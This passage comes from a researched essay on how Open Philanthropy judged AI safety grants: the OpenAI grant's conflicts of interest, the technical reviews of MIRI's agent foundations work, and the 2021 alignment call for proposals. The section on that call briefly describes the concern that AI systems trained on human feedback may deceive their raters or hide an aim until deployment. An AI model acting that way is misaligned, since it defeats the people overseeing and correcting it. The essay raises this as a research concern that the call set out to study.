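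It is hard to say how much the advisers' position affected what they advised. The investigation also included visits to OpenAI and conversations with other AI laboratories and safety organisations. And one of Christiano's relevant opinions was older than OpenAI itself. In May 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) reported his view that a safety-minded funder would probably reduce the risks by paying for AI work, even work that might speed AI up, since its presence could push the field towards safety. The OpenAI grant followed much the same reasoning. Christiano cannot have formed that opinion to please an employer that did not yet exist, although he was hardly a disinterested party in 2015 either, as he led one of the projects that won money in FLI's competition. (It is not clear whether he was the paid adviser on GiveWell's list.)

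### How people have judged the grant since

An early critic, Hoffman (2017), argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI could not really have wanted Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant for the money, since it was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion in backing OpenAI had announced. He thought OpenAI was getting the public approval of a leading AI safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he worried that people deciding where to give a year later would take it as an endorsement.

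The 3 per cent figure was misleading because most of the $1 billion never arrived. Musk had urged OpenAI to announce $1 billion so as not to look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's own later figures for its years as a non-profit: Musk gave under $45 million, and everyone else together gave over $90 million. If the second amount includes Open Philanthropy's whole grant, that grant made up about a fifth of the total.

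This weakens Hoffman's argument about price but supports another he made in reply to readers. If the money did matter to OpenAI, he wrote, then Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation whose mission he thought made AI more dangerous. Hoffman had ties of his own. He was the former GiveWell analyst who had shared a house with MIRI's director, and MIRI was competing for the same funder's money. His arguments should be judged on their merits, as should the advisers', but his case shows how few well-informed critics without such ties the field had.

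The board seat came to matter more in March 2019, two years into the three-year grant, when OpenAI announced a company within the non-profit that could pay investors a limited profit. Karnofsky was on the board at the time. He left in 2021, after Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, had left OpenAI and founded a rival, Anthropic. Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst who had shared the house with Hoffman and Soares, joined the board later that year.

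Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, before the board fired Sam Altman. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also distinguished the value of OpenAI from the value of the grant, much of which had gone towards securing a role in OpenAI's early decisions. He said this role had brought benefits but gave no example. Without one, his defence is hard to assess, because board discussions are confidential and nobody can know how OpenAI's early years would have gone without him.

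In November 2023, Toner and three other board members dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Critics saw this as proof that the influence Open Philanthropy had bought was worth little once it conflicted with the interests of staff and investors. Defenders answer that the outcome was in doubt for a few days, and that a board able to dismiss Altman had real power. Others think the seat was worth buying and the mistake came later, when people who cared about safety failed to keep enough votes on the board.

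People also disagree about whether the grant sped up AI. Its defenders point out that OpenAI already existed and would probably have gone to investors sooner without the money. Critics reply that this kind of research is a gamble, and that more money pays for more attempts. The money may have had a smaller effect than the grant's influence on where people chose to work. The grant made OpenAI seem like a respectable employer to people who worried about AI, and several years of work by talented researchers could easily matter more than $30 million.

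By 2026, little remained of the arrangement Open Philanthropy had joined. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a restructuring in October 2025, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. In May 2026, a court dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose. The company was then worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

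The advisers worked at OpenAI, but they were right when they told Open Philanthropy that it was one of the two leading laboratories of its kind, as that valuation shows. The dispute was over whether one or two board members could steer an organisation that would come to need billions of dollars, and expertise in machine learning is little help in judging that. Karnofsky might have learned more from someone who did not live with two OpenAI employees and who had watched outside directors try to restrain a fast-growing company.

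### Whether disclosure and recusal are enough

Open Philanthropy has chosen to manage such conflicts. It argued in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that refusing every grant involving a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities. This is a strong point, because in 2015 a rule against ties would have excluded a large share of the people who had thought about AI safety at all and left people who had not to judge the grant applications.

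Under Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy*, grantmakers keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might affect their work, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the grantmaker off the case. The organisation now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they consider attending as observers instead. Open Philanthropy's 2025 version of the policy lists, as one example of a conflict, a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Karnofsky was in that position after Daniela Amodei became a vice-president at OpenAI.

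These rules are much better than none and would probably catch the most obvious favouritism, but they work less well for technical advice. Telling an approver that an adviser works for the applicant helps only if the approver can correct for the adviser's bias. If Amodei had said that OpenAI's research was the best in the world, a rival researcher could have judged how much to discount the claim, but a grantmaker without the technical knowledge would have known only that it might be too generous. The grantmaker might then have ignored good advice, or accepted bad advice and felt that they had been careful.

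Recusal works only if someone else can do the review. Coefficient Giving concedes this by making its response to a conflict of interest depend partly on "the availability of reasonable alternative reviewers". In 2017 the obvious alternatives to OpenAI's researchers were at DeepMind, its main competitor, or at universities that were losing staff to both. Open Philanthropy also relied on the same small group of advisers for other decisions, and Amodei and Christiano had taken part in its review of MIRI in 2016. The published rules apply to staff and have no separate procedure for outside advisers, who may have more influence on a technical question than the grantmaker does.

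A list of an adviser's relationships cannot include future ones. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. His wife is its president, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* said the resulting financial stake made it "impossible for him to be seen as independent" wherever he worked. Nothing suggests that he expected this in 2017, when Anthropic did not exist. But anyone who advises on AI safety grants can guess that their next job may be with a grantee or an AI company, and they may be reluctant to offend either. Friends can also share a mistaken idea about which research matters, and if one is recused and another takes over, the mistake remains.

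Outsiders could once make some of these corrections themselves. In August 2017, five months after announcing the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of relationships and removed most of the old ones. It said that its thinking about what to share had changed and that some disclosures had intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy had put its account of the 2015 competition on its own website almost unchanged, but the version there now has no list of ties. The OpenAI disclosure is still up.

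The privacy concern is reasonable, since few people want their housemates listed on a foundation's website. But withholding these details makes it harder for researchers elsewhere in the field to spot a biased judgment, and they are the people best able to do so because they know the work and have no part in the decision. Open Philanthropy itself complained in *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* that working behind closed doors makes it hard for outsiders to "learn from and critique philanthropists' work". It could partly address both concerns by publishing the kind of conflict and the remedy without the names, for example that an adviser worked for the applicant and that someone with no ties to the applicant reviewed the same question.

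Donors may soon have similar conflicts. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of safety money to the stock market listings of AI companies. A grantmaker that depends on that money may have to judge research that could embarrass those companies. Recusing one person would not help much, because the whole organisation would have the same interest.

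## Reviewing work few could judge: the MIRI grants, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy again turned to its technical advisers for help deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI worked outside universities on problems that did not fit neatly into any academic field, and Open Philanthropy knew of few people who were clearly qualified to assess its research. It therefore organised an unusually thorough review and published much of the result. Between 2016 and 2020 it recommended four general grants to MIRI, totalling $14.6 million.

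### What MIRI was trying to work out

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, mainly in agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. Its researchers wanted to describe exactly how an AI system ought to reason and make decisions, leaving aside how fast it would run or how anyone would build it.

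Daniel Dewey, a program officer who assessed this work for Open Philanthropy, found the case for it hard to state precisely. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) gives the simple version he settled on after many conversations with MIRI. In this version, advanced AI will have huge effects, and people may be unable to correct it once it is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. In a reply to Dewey's essay, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, compared these mistakes to a seemingly small decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C stores text, which still causes security holes.

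One of the main problems MIRI studied was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but would take too long to work out. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) explained it with the digits of π. Nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7, so a sensible person would put the chance at about 1 in 10. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because the definition of π already settles the digit, so the probability has to be 0 or 1. In effect, the theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what they know.

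Real AI systems face the same difficulty. Dewey's example was AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The rules determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly, but there are far too many possible games to check, so the program has to estimate the answer.

MIRI wanted general rules for making such estimates. The probabilities should be consistent with logic, so that the chances of the digit being each value from 0 to 9 add up to 1. They should also reflect patterns, so that a reasoner who has seen many digits of π and found no regularity gives each value the same chance of coming next. By the spring of 2016 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each requirement. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, admitted that neither was very interesting on its own. But MIRI had been surprised to find that the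 simple ways of meeting the two requirements were incompatible.

### Who reviewed what

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months. The coherence paper dealt with respecting logic, while the delays paper dealt with patterns, treating the problem as forecasting in which the right answers arrive late. A third paper described software that can reason about its own proofs. The other two were an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy and logical induction, an unpublished result that combined the requirements of the first two papers. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, now one of its advisers, might have helped to write.

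Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave different questions to different people.

| Who | What they judged | Main kind of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Seven computer science professors and one graduate student | Whether the arguments were sound, how new and how difficult the results were, and whether they improved the theory of reasoning | Contributory expertise in nearby fields |
| Four technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt | How far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more of them would reduce the risks from AI | Contributory expertise in machine learning, with varying knowledge of MIRI's ideas |
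| Daniel Dewey | How the agenda as a whole related to making AI safer | Interactional expertise, from about 100 hours of study and many talks with MIRI's staff |
| Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky | MIRI's management and budget (Beckstead) and, with Dewey, the size of the grant | Experience of judging organisations and advisers, which is closest to referred discrimination |

This division made sense. A professor who works on theorem-proving software can judge whether a result about such software is new without an opinion on AI risk. The advisers had thought about AI risk, but some were less familiar with logic.

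Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Two outsiders also read each paper, except the one on self-checking software, for which Open Philanthropy found only one suitable person. No outsider reviewed the work on logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on it and wrote their own reviews. Afterwards the advisers met Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky for a full day to compare impressions.

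Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky made the decision, and none of them was a working researcher in logic or machine learning. Beckstead had trained as a philosopher. Dewey was a former software engineer who had studied AI risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky came from finance and charity evaluation, but he had been arguing with MIRI in public since he wrote a long critique of it in 2012. He therefore knew MIRI's arguments well, but he probably did not know its theorems well.

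The advisers also had a research agenda of their own. As MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant, all four had just helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out safety problems for machine learning researchers. Even an honest adviser with none of the personal and professional ties described earlier will tend to prefer the approach they chose for themselves. One adviser, asked whether other work did more to solve the delays paper's problem, listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt and warned that the selection was "very biased".

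A reader of Dewey's essay complained in 2017 that all four advisers either came from machine learning or favoured it. Another reader replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach and moved away from it. The critic then named people on a specialist forum whom Open Philanthropy could have asked. But two of them, Kosoy and Abram Demski, had written or helped to write papers under review, and three of the people named had since joined MIRI. Most people who knew agent foundations well seem to have believed in it, so Open Philanthropy could have found very few reviewers who were both knowledgeable and detached.

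### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the papers as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared all the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would get much more done.

The paper on self-checking software was the exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An adviser said they were "not well qualified" to judge its technical quality, then called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

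Open Philanthropy chose two outside specialists for their knowledge of the subject, but they disagreed about how difficult the delays paper's main results were and what earlier work had covered. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. The other thought an expert such as a junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and then a month or two to write a correct proof. One listed many earlier papers on learning from delayed answers and said that some of their results held even with unlimited delays, while the other knew of no earlier paper on unlimited delays. A program officer who had consulted only one of them would have formed a different view of the paper.

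The same paper is a good example of how technical referred expertise can help or mislead. One of the outsiders asked why MIRI had not used the simplest standard method, which gives each forecaster a weight and reduces it when the forecaster does badly. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail. Suppose one toss of a fair coin determines the answers to a thousand questions, and a new toss determines the answers to the next batch. If the first toss is heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads will be right a thousand times in a row. The standard method will give that forecaster almost all the weight when the next batch begins, although the right forecast is still 50 per cent.

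If Soares was right, the reviewer had applied good methods from online learning, which update their forecasts as data arrive, to a problem they did not suit. But the reviewer also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, serious enough that MIRI published clarifications. The reviewer's outside knowledge probably led to a mistake on the first point and revealed a real weakness on the second. Both points could be debated in technical terms, which is an advantage of this kind of judgment over an opinion about MIRI's character.

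Relevance mattered more to the grant, and the advisers' doubts about it were easier to follow. One adviser expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, so problems about machines that prove theorems about themselves would rarely arise. Another pointed out that the coherence paper guaranteed only what a system would do eventually. A system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. This adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which fixes a popular learning algorithm's known tendency to overestimate future rewards.

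Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but he expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it anyway and thought MIRI could add more by working on problems they would not work on. So part of this disagreement was about how a small non-profit should use its time rather than about mathematics.

Most advisers did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks from AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research the funder might support. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative".

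The advisers were just as cautious. The adviser who criticised the coherence paper wrote that it did not feel "to my aesthetic" like a deep result, and thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the paper. This kind of taste comes from doing research and often has some value, but this adviser had developed theirs mainly in machine learning.

### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to forecast them. Soares gave the coherence paper a 20 per cent chance of a "good" verdict from outsiders, the delays paper 8 per cent and the paper on self-checking software 10 per cent. He expected outsiders to say that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that they didn't quite see its purpose. He also predicted that someone would accuse the delays paper of ignoring obvious simplifications.

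Much of what Soares predicted came true, though he was wrong about the paper that reviewers liked best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found a real error in the delays paper. He described all the probabilities as rough.

MIRI's broader prediction was more awkward for Open Philanthropy. It said that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviews carry little information. Bayes' rule shows why:

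odds of real progress after a poor review = odds before × (chance of a poor review if there was progress ÷ chance of a poor review if there was none)

Suppose a funder starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the research is making progress. If the chance of a poor review is 80 per cent when research is making progress and 90 per cent when it isn't, a poor review should lower the funder's estimate only to 47 per cent.

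MIRI may have overstated this. The self-checking paper left out nearly all of its AI safety motivation, but its outside reviewer still saw its merits. The advisers also had far more time with MIRI's ideas than the professors did. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction fairly and said it saw no other compelling way to measure progress besides the long conversations it was already having.

One of the questions Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers was how hard MIRI's work would be for someone else to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had argued before the reviews that difficulty was a poor measure of that work. He wrote that the techniques that end up in safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have found them. He saw a hard-looking proof as a sign that MIRI was still floundering.

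This argument has some merit, since many important ideas look obvious afterwards, but it is little use to a funder. If easy results may be profound and hard results may be a sign of confusion, no review of the results can count against the research, and the funder has to trust the researchers.

Soares was more accommodating and accepted many of the criticisms. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it is to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrives first. He admitted that MIRI chose its problems partly because of mathematical intuitions that were very hard to convey. MIRI also said that the coherence and delays papers, which reviewers had found unimportant, had led directly to logical induction. It wrote that if the reviewers couldn't foresee this, either MIRI had explained itself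 badly or nobody could have judged the papers' importance just by reading them.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because of the technical review, it instead gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own unfavorable verdict. Christiano had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers and was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. His optimism may also reflect the fact that people who spend years on a subject tend to be the ones who found it promising to begin with, although he had since moved to a different approach and so had less reason than most to favor the old one. Collins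 and Evans's point about distance and certainty would also suggest that the adviser closest to the work would be the slowest to dismiss it.

The other reasons had less to do with the papers. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers agreed that it deserved some support for that. It also brought new people into the field and thought about AI in a way few others did. Some of its staff were starting to work on machine learning, which might suit Open Philanthropy better. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and part of the grant compensated MIRI for that.

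Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". In the scheme of Collins and colleagues, this step belongs to resourcing, the part of the decision that concerns priorities. The advisers' technical judgments had led Open Philanthropy to rule out the largest grant, but it could not use expertise in logic to judge whether half a million dollars would send the right message to other donors.

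### One enthusiastic reviewer

By mid-2017, Dewey had estimated about a 20 per cent chance that mature agent foundations research would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He then halved this to 10 per cent because he thought that training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback would probably make MIRI's work unnecessary.

Dewey's case was only partly about the science. He had found no example of a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner helping anyone fix or design a working AI system. He also gave weight to how few AI researchers had become strong advocates of MIRI's work, and on that point his advisers' opinion was "probably the single biggest data point". But he thought MIRI's staff were thoughtful and had a good record on AI risk, so 1 per cent would be too low. Dewey had enough interactional expertise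 to follow the arguments, but his final number depended heavily on his opinion of the people making them.

Dewey tested this reasoning against MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Few professional philosophers had taken up that work either, but he was confident that it was a significant advance. A very small number of philosophers who he knew had studied it seriously had told him so, and he attributed the others' lack of engagement to social barriers and poor communication. He did not explain AI researchers' lack of engagement with the rest of MIRI's work the same way, because he knew of no comparable group who had studied it and been impressed.

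In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, mainly because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. A few months earlier, Dewey had thought MIRI was about the right size and had been ambivalent about funding its growth.

MIRI's *Research* describes logical induction through a market. For each mathematical statement there is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The price can change from day to day as the reasoner calculates, so a price of 50 cents on day n means a probability of 50 per cent on that day:

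Pₙ(φ) = 0.5

Here φ is the statement. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast and that risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from it over time.

The digits of π show how this produces sensible probabilities. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, although only a tenth of such statements turn out to be true. A trader could keep selling these shares for 30 cents each and paying out 10 cents on average, and so profit without limit. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so its prices have to move towards 10 cents, even though nobody gave it a rule about digits. MIRI proved that an algorithm with this property exists, and that many other desirable properties follow from it. The algorithm was not meant to be practical.

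This was a better result than either of the papers that led to it, and it made the 2016 judgment of limited progress look somewhat harsh. But Open Philanthropy explained its change of mind in terms of the reviewer. According to Open Philanthropy, this person:

- was interested in AI safety;
- was an outstanding researcher in the opinion of at least one of its close advisers;
- had a general reputation as outstanding among machine learning researchers.

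A reviewer interested in AI safety is more likely to have followed MIRI's reasons for choosing a problem, and so to have some interactional expertise, though interest is not a technical qualification and also makes the reviewer more likely to be sympathetic. The adviser's high opinion of the reviewer is an example of domain-specific discrimination, the ability of insiders to judge their colleagues. It drew on technical knowledge, but that knowledge was the adviser's and concerned the reviewer's other work. Reputation is the most clearly social criterion, since an outsider can learn it from a few conversations. The reviewer's reputation was for machine learning, whereas logical induction is a result about logic and computation.

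All three criteria are reasons to trust a reviewer, but none shows that the reviewer was right about this result. Open Philanthropy's staff had limited means of checking the technical part, which was the review itself. Choosing a reviewer by reputation and relying on their verdict may have been the best the staff could do, and a researcher of that standing had something to lose by praising bad mathematics.

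The grant also raises a statistical problem. Open Philanthropy said that it had previously found nobody who met these criteria to a comparable extent and was comparably excited. The more people a funder asks, the more likely it is to find an enthusiast by chance. Suppose each reader has a 10 per cent chance of loving a result that is in fact unimportant. Among 12 readers, the number in the 2016 review, the chance of at least one enthusiast is

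1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

or 72 per cent.

Open Philanthropy concluded only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. One well-informed enthusiast is reasonable evidence for that, because research that later proves important often has only a few admirers at first. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, and it said it would not normally make a grant of this size because of one review alone. It was also more willing to make a large grant because it had by then made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

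### A committee sets the sums

For the next two grants, Open Philanthropy relied on a new committee instead of a single program officer. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that staff had struggled to decide how much to give their largest grantees in the effective altruism movement, and to understand each one well enough to hold it to account. The committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew these organisations.

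Members read material the organisations had submitted and met to discuss it. Each then divided a fixed budget among several grantees and could vote to save part of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the size of each grant. It did not require a majority or consensus, because it wanted to leave room for individual judgment.

Averaging the votes lets one member's strong opinion affect the size of a grant. Suppose five members vote to give an organisation $1 million, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $10 million. Three of the five favour $1 million, but the average is $3 million. Averaging formalised what had happened in 2017, when one person's enthusiasm raised MIRI's grant despite the doubts of several others.

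The committee's votes set MIRI's award at $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). In 2020 the votes set the award at $7,703,750, more than half the total of Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI.

The kind of expertise behind these figures is harder to identify. Members had to know the organisations, which is different from knowing the science. Those who worked on alignment could use domain-specific discrimination, since they would have known MIRI's researchers and what colleagues thought of them. The rest used something closer to referred discrimination, or to the ordinary skill of judging a non-profit's plans. Averaging can cancel individual errors only when people make different ones, and these members may have made similar ones, since Open Philanthropy described them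 as "a small set of close-in people".

The technical questions remained open. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years and to look for a stronger case that was easier to evaluate. In its published explanations for 2019 and 2020, it mentioned no new review of the research. It wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and referred readers to the committee for the amount. Reviewing the work would also have been harder by then, because MIRI had announced in late 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private.

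Open Philanthropy called the committee's process an experiment and warned that other donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they did. In MIRI's case, the most detailed technical review was for the smallest grant, but a donor who saw the grants grow from $500,000 to $7.7 million could easily have assumed that experts had become steadily more convinced by the research. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to two of its own teams.

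### The 2016 verdict ten years later

MIRI has largely given up the research that Open Philanthropy reviewed. In 2024 it announced that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It now tries to persuade governments to halt the development of increasingly general AI. It still does a little alignment research, but its recent output is mostly policy papers, memos and news about AI.

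The agent foundations team left as part of this change. MIRI (2024) said its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it continue as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. One MIRI employee said the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad the research existed. A new network applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received only fairly small sums.

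The advisers' firmest judgment has held up well. They said MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that period has passed, and deep learning is still dominant. In August 2026, in the discussion of Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an early contributor to agent foundations called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" that had little connection to aligning the AI now under development. He had no obvious reason to play down his own subject. MIRI said it gave up because time was too short, which is close to what the advisers had feared.

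But this judgment covered only the short scenario. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of that scenario at 10 per cent or more, which left plenty of room for slower ones. The advisers agreed much less about the slower scenarios, and some thought a version of MIRI's research could be very valuable. It was still reasonable to give the short scenario extra weight, since a funder would have less time to correct its mistakes. That scenario also looks much more likely now than it did then.

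The judgment of limited progress has held up less well. Within months, the two papers that reviewers liked least had contributed to logical induction, a result that impressed an outstanding researcher. Open Philanthropy had asked the reviewers to judge each paper separately, so they could easily miss what the two would lead to together. Open Philanthropy might have done better to wait until logical induction was written up and send it to the same professors, which would have tested whether MIRI's best work could impress outsiders.

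Researchers still disagree about whether other research was a better use of the money. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, argues that safety research based on machine learning, the approach that won out, was worse than it looked in 2016. He says it helped the leading AI companies make their systems more capable, and so hastened the danger it was meant to reduce. MIRI's programme failed without doing much harm, which Ngo counts strongly in its favour. Others reply that capable AI was always going to be easier to build than safe AI, and that no realistic choice by funders would have changed that.

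Wei Dai, whom one of the 2016 advisers had credited with early interest in logical uncertainty, rejected the idea that MIRI was the safe choice. He pointed out that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and argued that a larger grant would have helped it try. Ngo doubted that this was still the plan in 2016 and asked for evidence. Dai cited MIRI's plan from around 2013, which to his knowledge it had never clearly retracted. He also cited a former employee's recollection that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt.

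Ngo and others also think that agent foundations never had a fair trial, because only a handful of people worked on it while thousands improved deep learning. They point out that physics and biology looked hopelessly messy before Newton and Darwin. Lack of money can explain only part of why so few people worked on it at MIRI, which received $14.6 million from its most sceptical large funder and also had other donors. MIRI's leaders lost hope in the research after those grants, and they knew it better than any of its reviewers.

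## From outside advisers to specialist staff: Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy had to judge the quality of MIRI's research after MIRI asked for money. With a request for proposals, the funder first decides which research it wants and then invites people to do it, so it makes some of its most important technical judgments before reading any applications. Open Philanthropy ran two broad requests for proposals in technical safety research, in 2021 and 2025. In between, it lost nearly everyone who had worked on such grants and slowly built a new team.

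### Four directions and a shrinking team

The 2021 request was for alignment projects that used deep learning. Beckstead and Bergal offered up to $1 million over two years for work in any of four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks from AI;
- better ways for people to give AI systems feedback;
- interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a neural network;
- AI systems that are truthful and honest.

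Nick Beckstead had led the MIRI review, and Asya Bergal spent half her time on technical grants. They worried about what could happen when people train AI systems by rating their behaviour. A task may be too complex for people to rate well, or the system may learn to deceive them. A system may also behave well throughout training and then pursue a different aim once in use, either because it responds wrongly to new situations or because it had been hiding that aim.

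Applicants had two to five pages, mostly to describe their experiments and the results they hoped for. They also had to explain how success would make a disaster less likely, and Beckstead and Bergal promised to examine that explanation critically. A machine learning professor could write most of the proposal from ordinary professional experience, but the explanation required familiarity with the arguments about AI risk.

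Outside researchers helped write the request. Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* credits Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four advisers on MIRI, as a co-author of the section on measuring risks, and the AI safety researcher Owain Evans as a co-author of the one on truthfulness. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy also posted a draft on a forum for alignment researchers and asked for comments. *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP* warned that Open Philanthropy was unlikely to add or remove research directions by then, so commenters could improve the descriptions but had little chance of changing which directions were included.

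By the deadline in January 2022, most of the team had left for other roles, including Daniel Dewey, Catherine Olsson and Beckstead, who all left during 2021. Holden Karnofsky took over the larger grants, and Bergal handled the smaller ones, including those from this request for proposals. Only one of the two people who had mainly written the request remained to apply its standards.

The first awards came to about $14.5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), and Good Ventures later recorded a total of $16.6 million. Of the 24 recipients in the first list, 19 worked at universities or similar institutes. The request therefore brought in many academics who worked on deep learning, which the 2015 competition had failed to do. Academics were also easier for a short-staffed funder to judge, because it could learn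 a lot about their ability from published work and colleagues' opinions, although neither shows whether a new project will make AI safer.

### One grantmaker for a whole field

Ajeya Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy for six years before she made a grant. She wrote long reports on when transformative AI might arrive and how it might go wrong. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its foundation had promised grants to hundreds of people, who now expected to lose the money or feared having to return it. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for applications, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks.

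Cotra stayed on to run the technical grants. In 2023 the forum post *There should be more AI safety orgs* urged people to found new research groups, and she replied that they should not expect to get money from Open Philanthropy easily. She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants. After the FTX cases, she had spent much of her time renewing old grants and assessing proposals that existing advisers had passed on. She had put off open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications.

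Cotra said that new organisations often brought complications that academic grants did not, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on them, so she had to think through each case from the beginning, which took more time than she had.

This arrangement favoured people with connections, because an adviser could recommend a researcher to Cotra but a stranger with an equally good idea had no open call to answer. Funding grew despite the shortage of staff. Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to technical research in 2022 and a similar amount in the first nine months or so of 2023, each considerably more than in the years when more people had worked on the grants.

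Cotra was also dissatisfied with how Open Philanthropy had made its decisions. She thought most technical grants from 2015 to 2022 were based on a rule of thumb: "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." That fairly describes the reasons Open Philanthropy gave for trusting the enthusiastic reviewer in 2017. But the MIRI review went much further than that, and Cotra was outside the team for most of those years.

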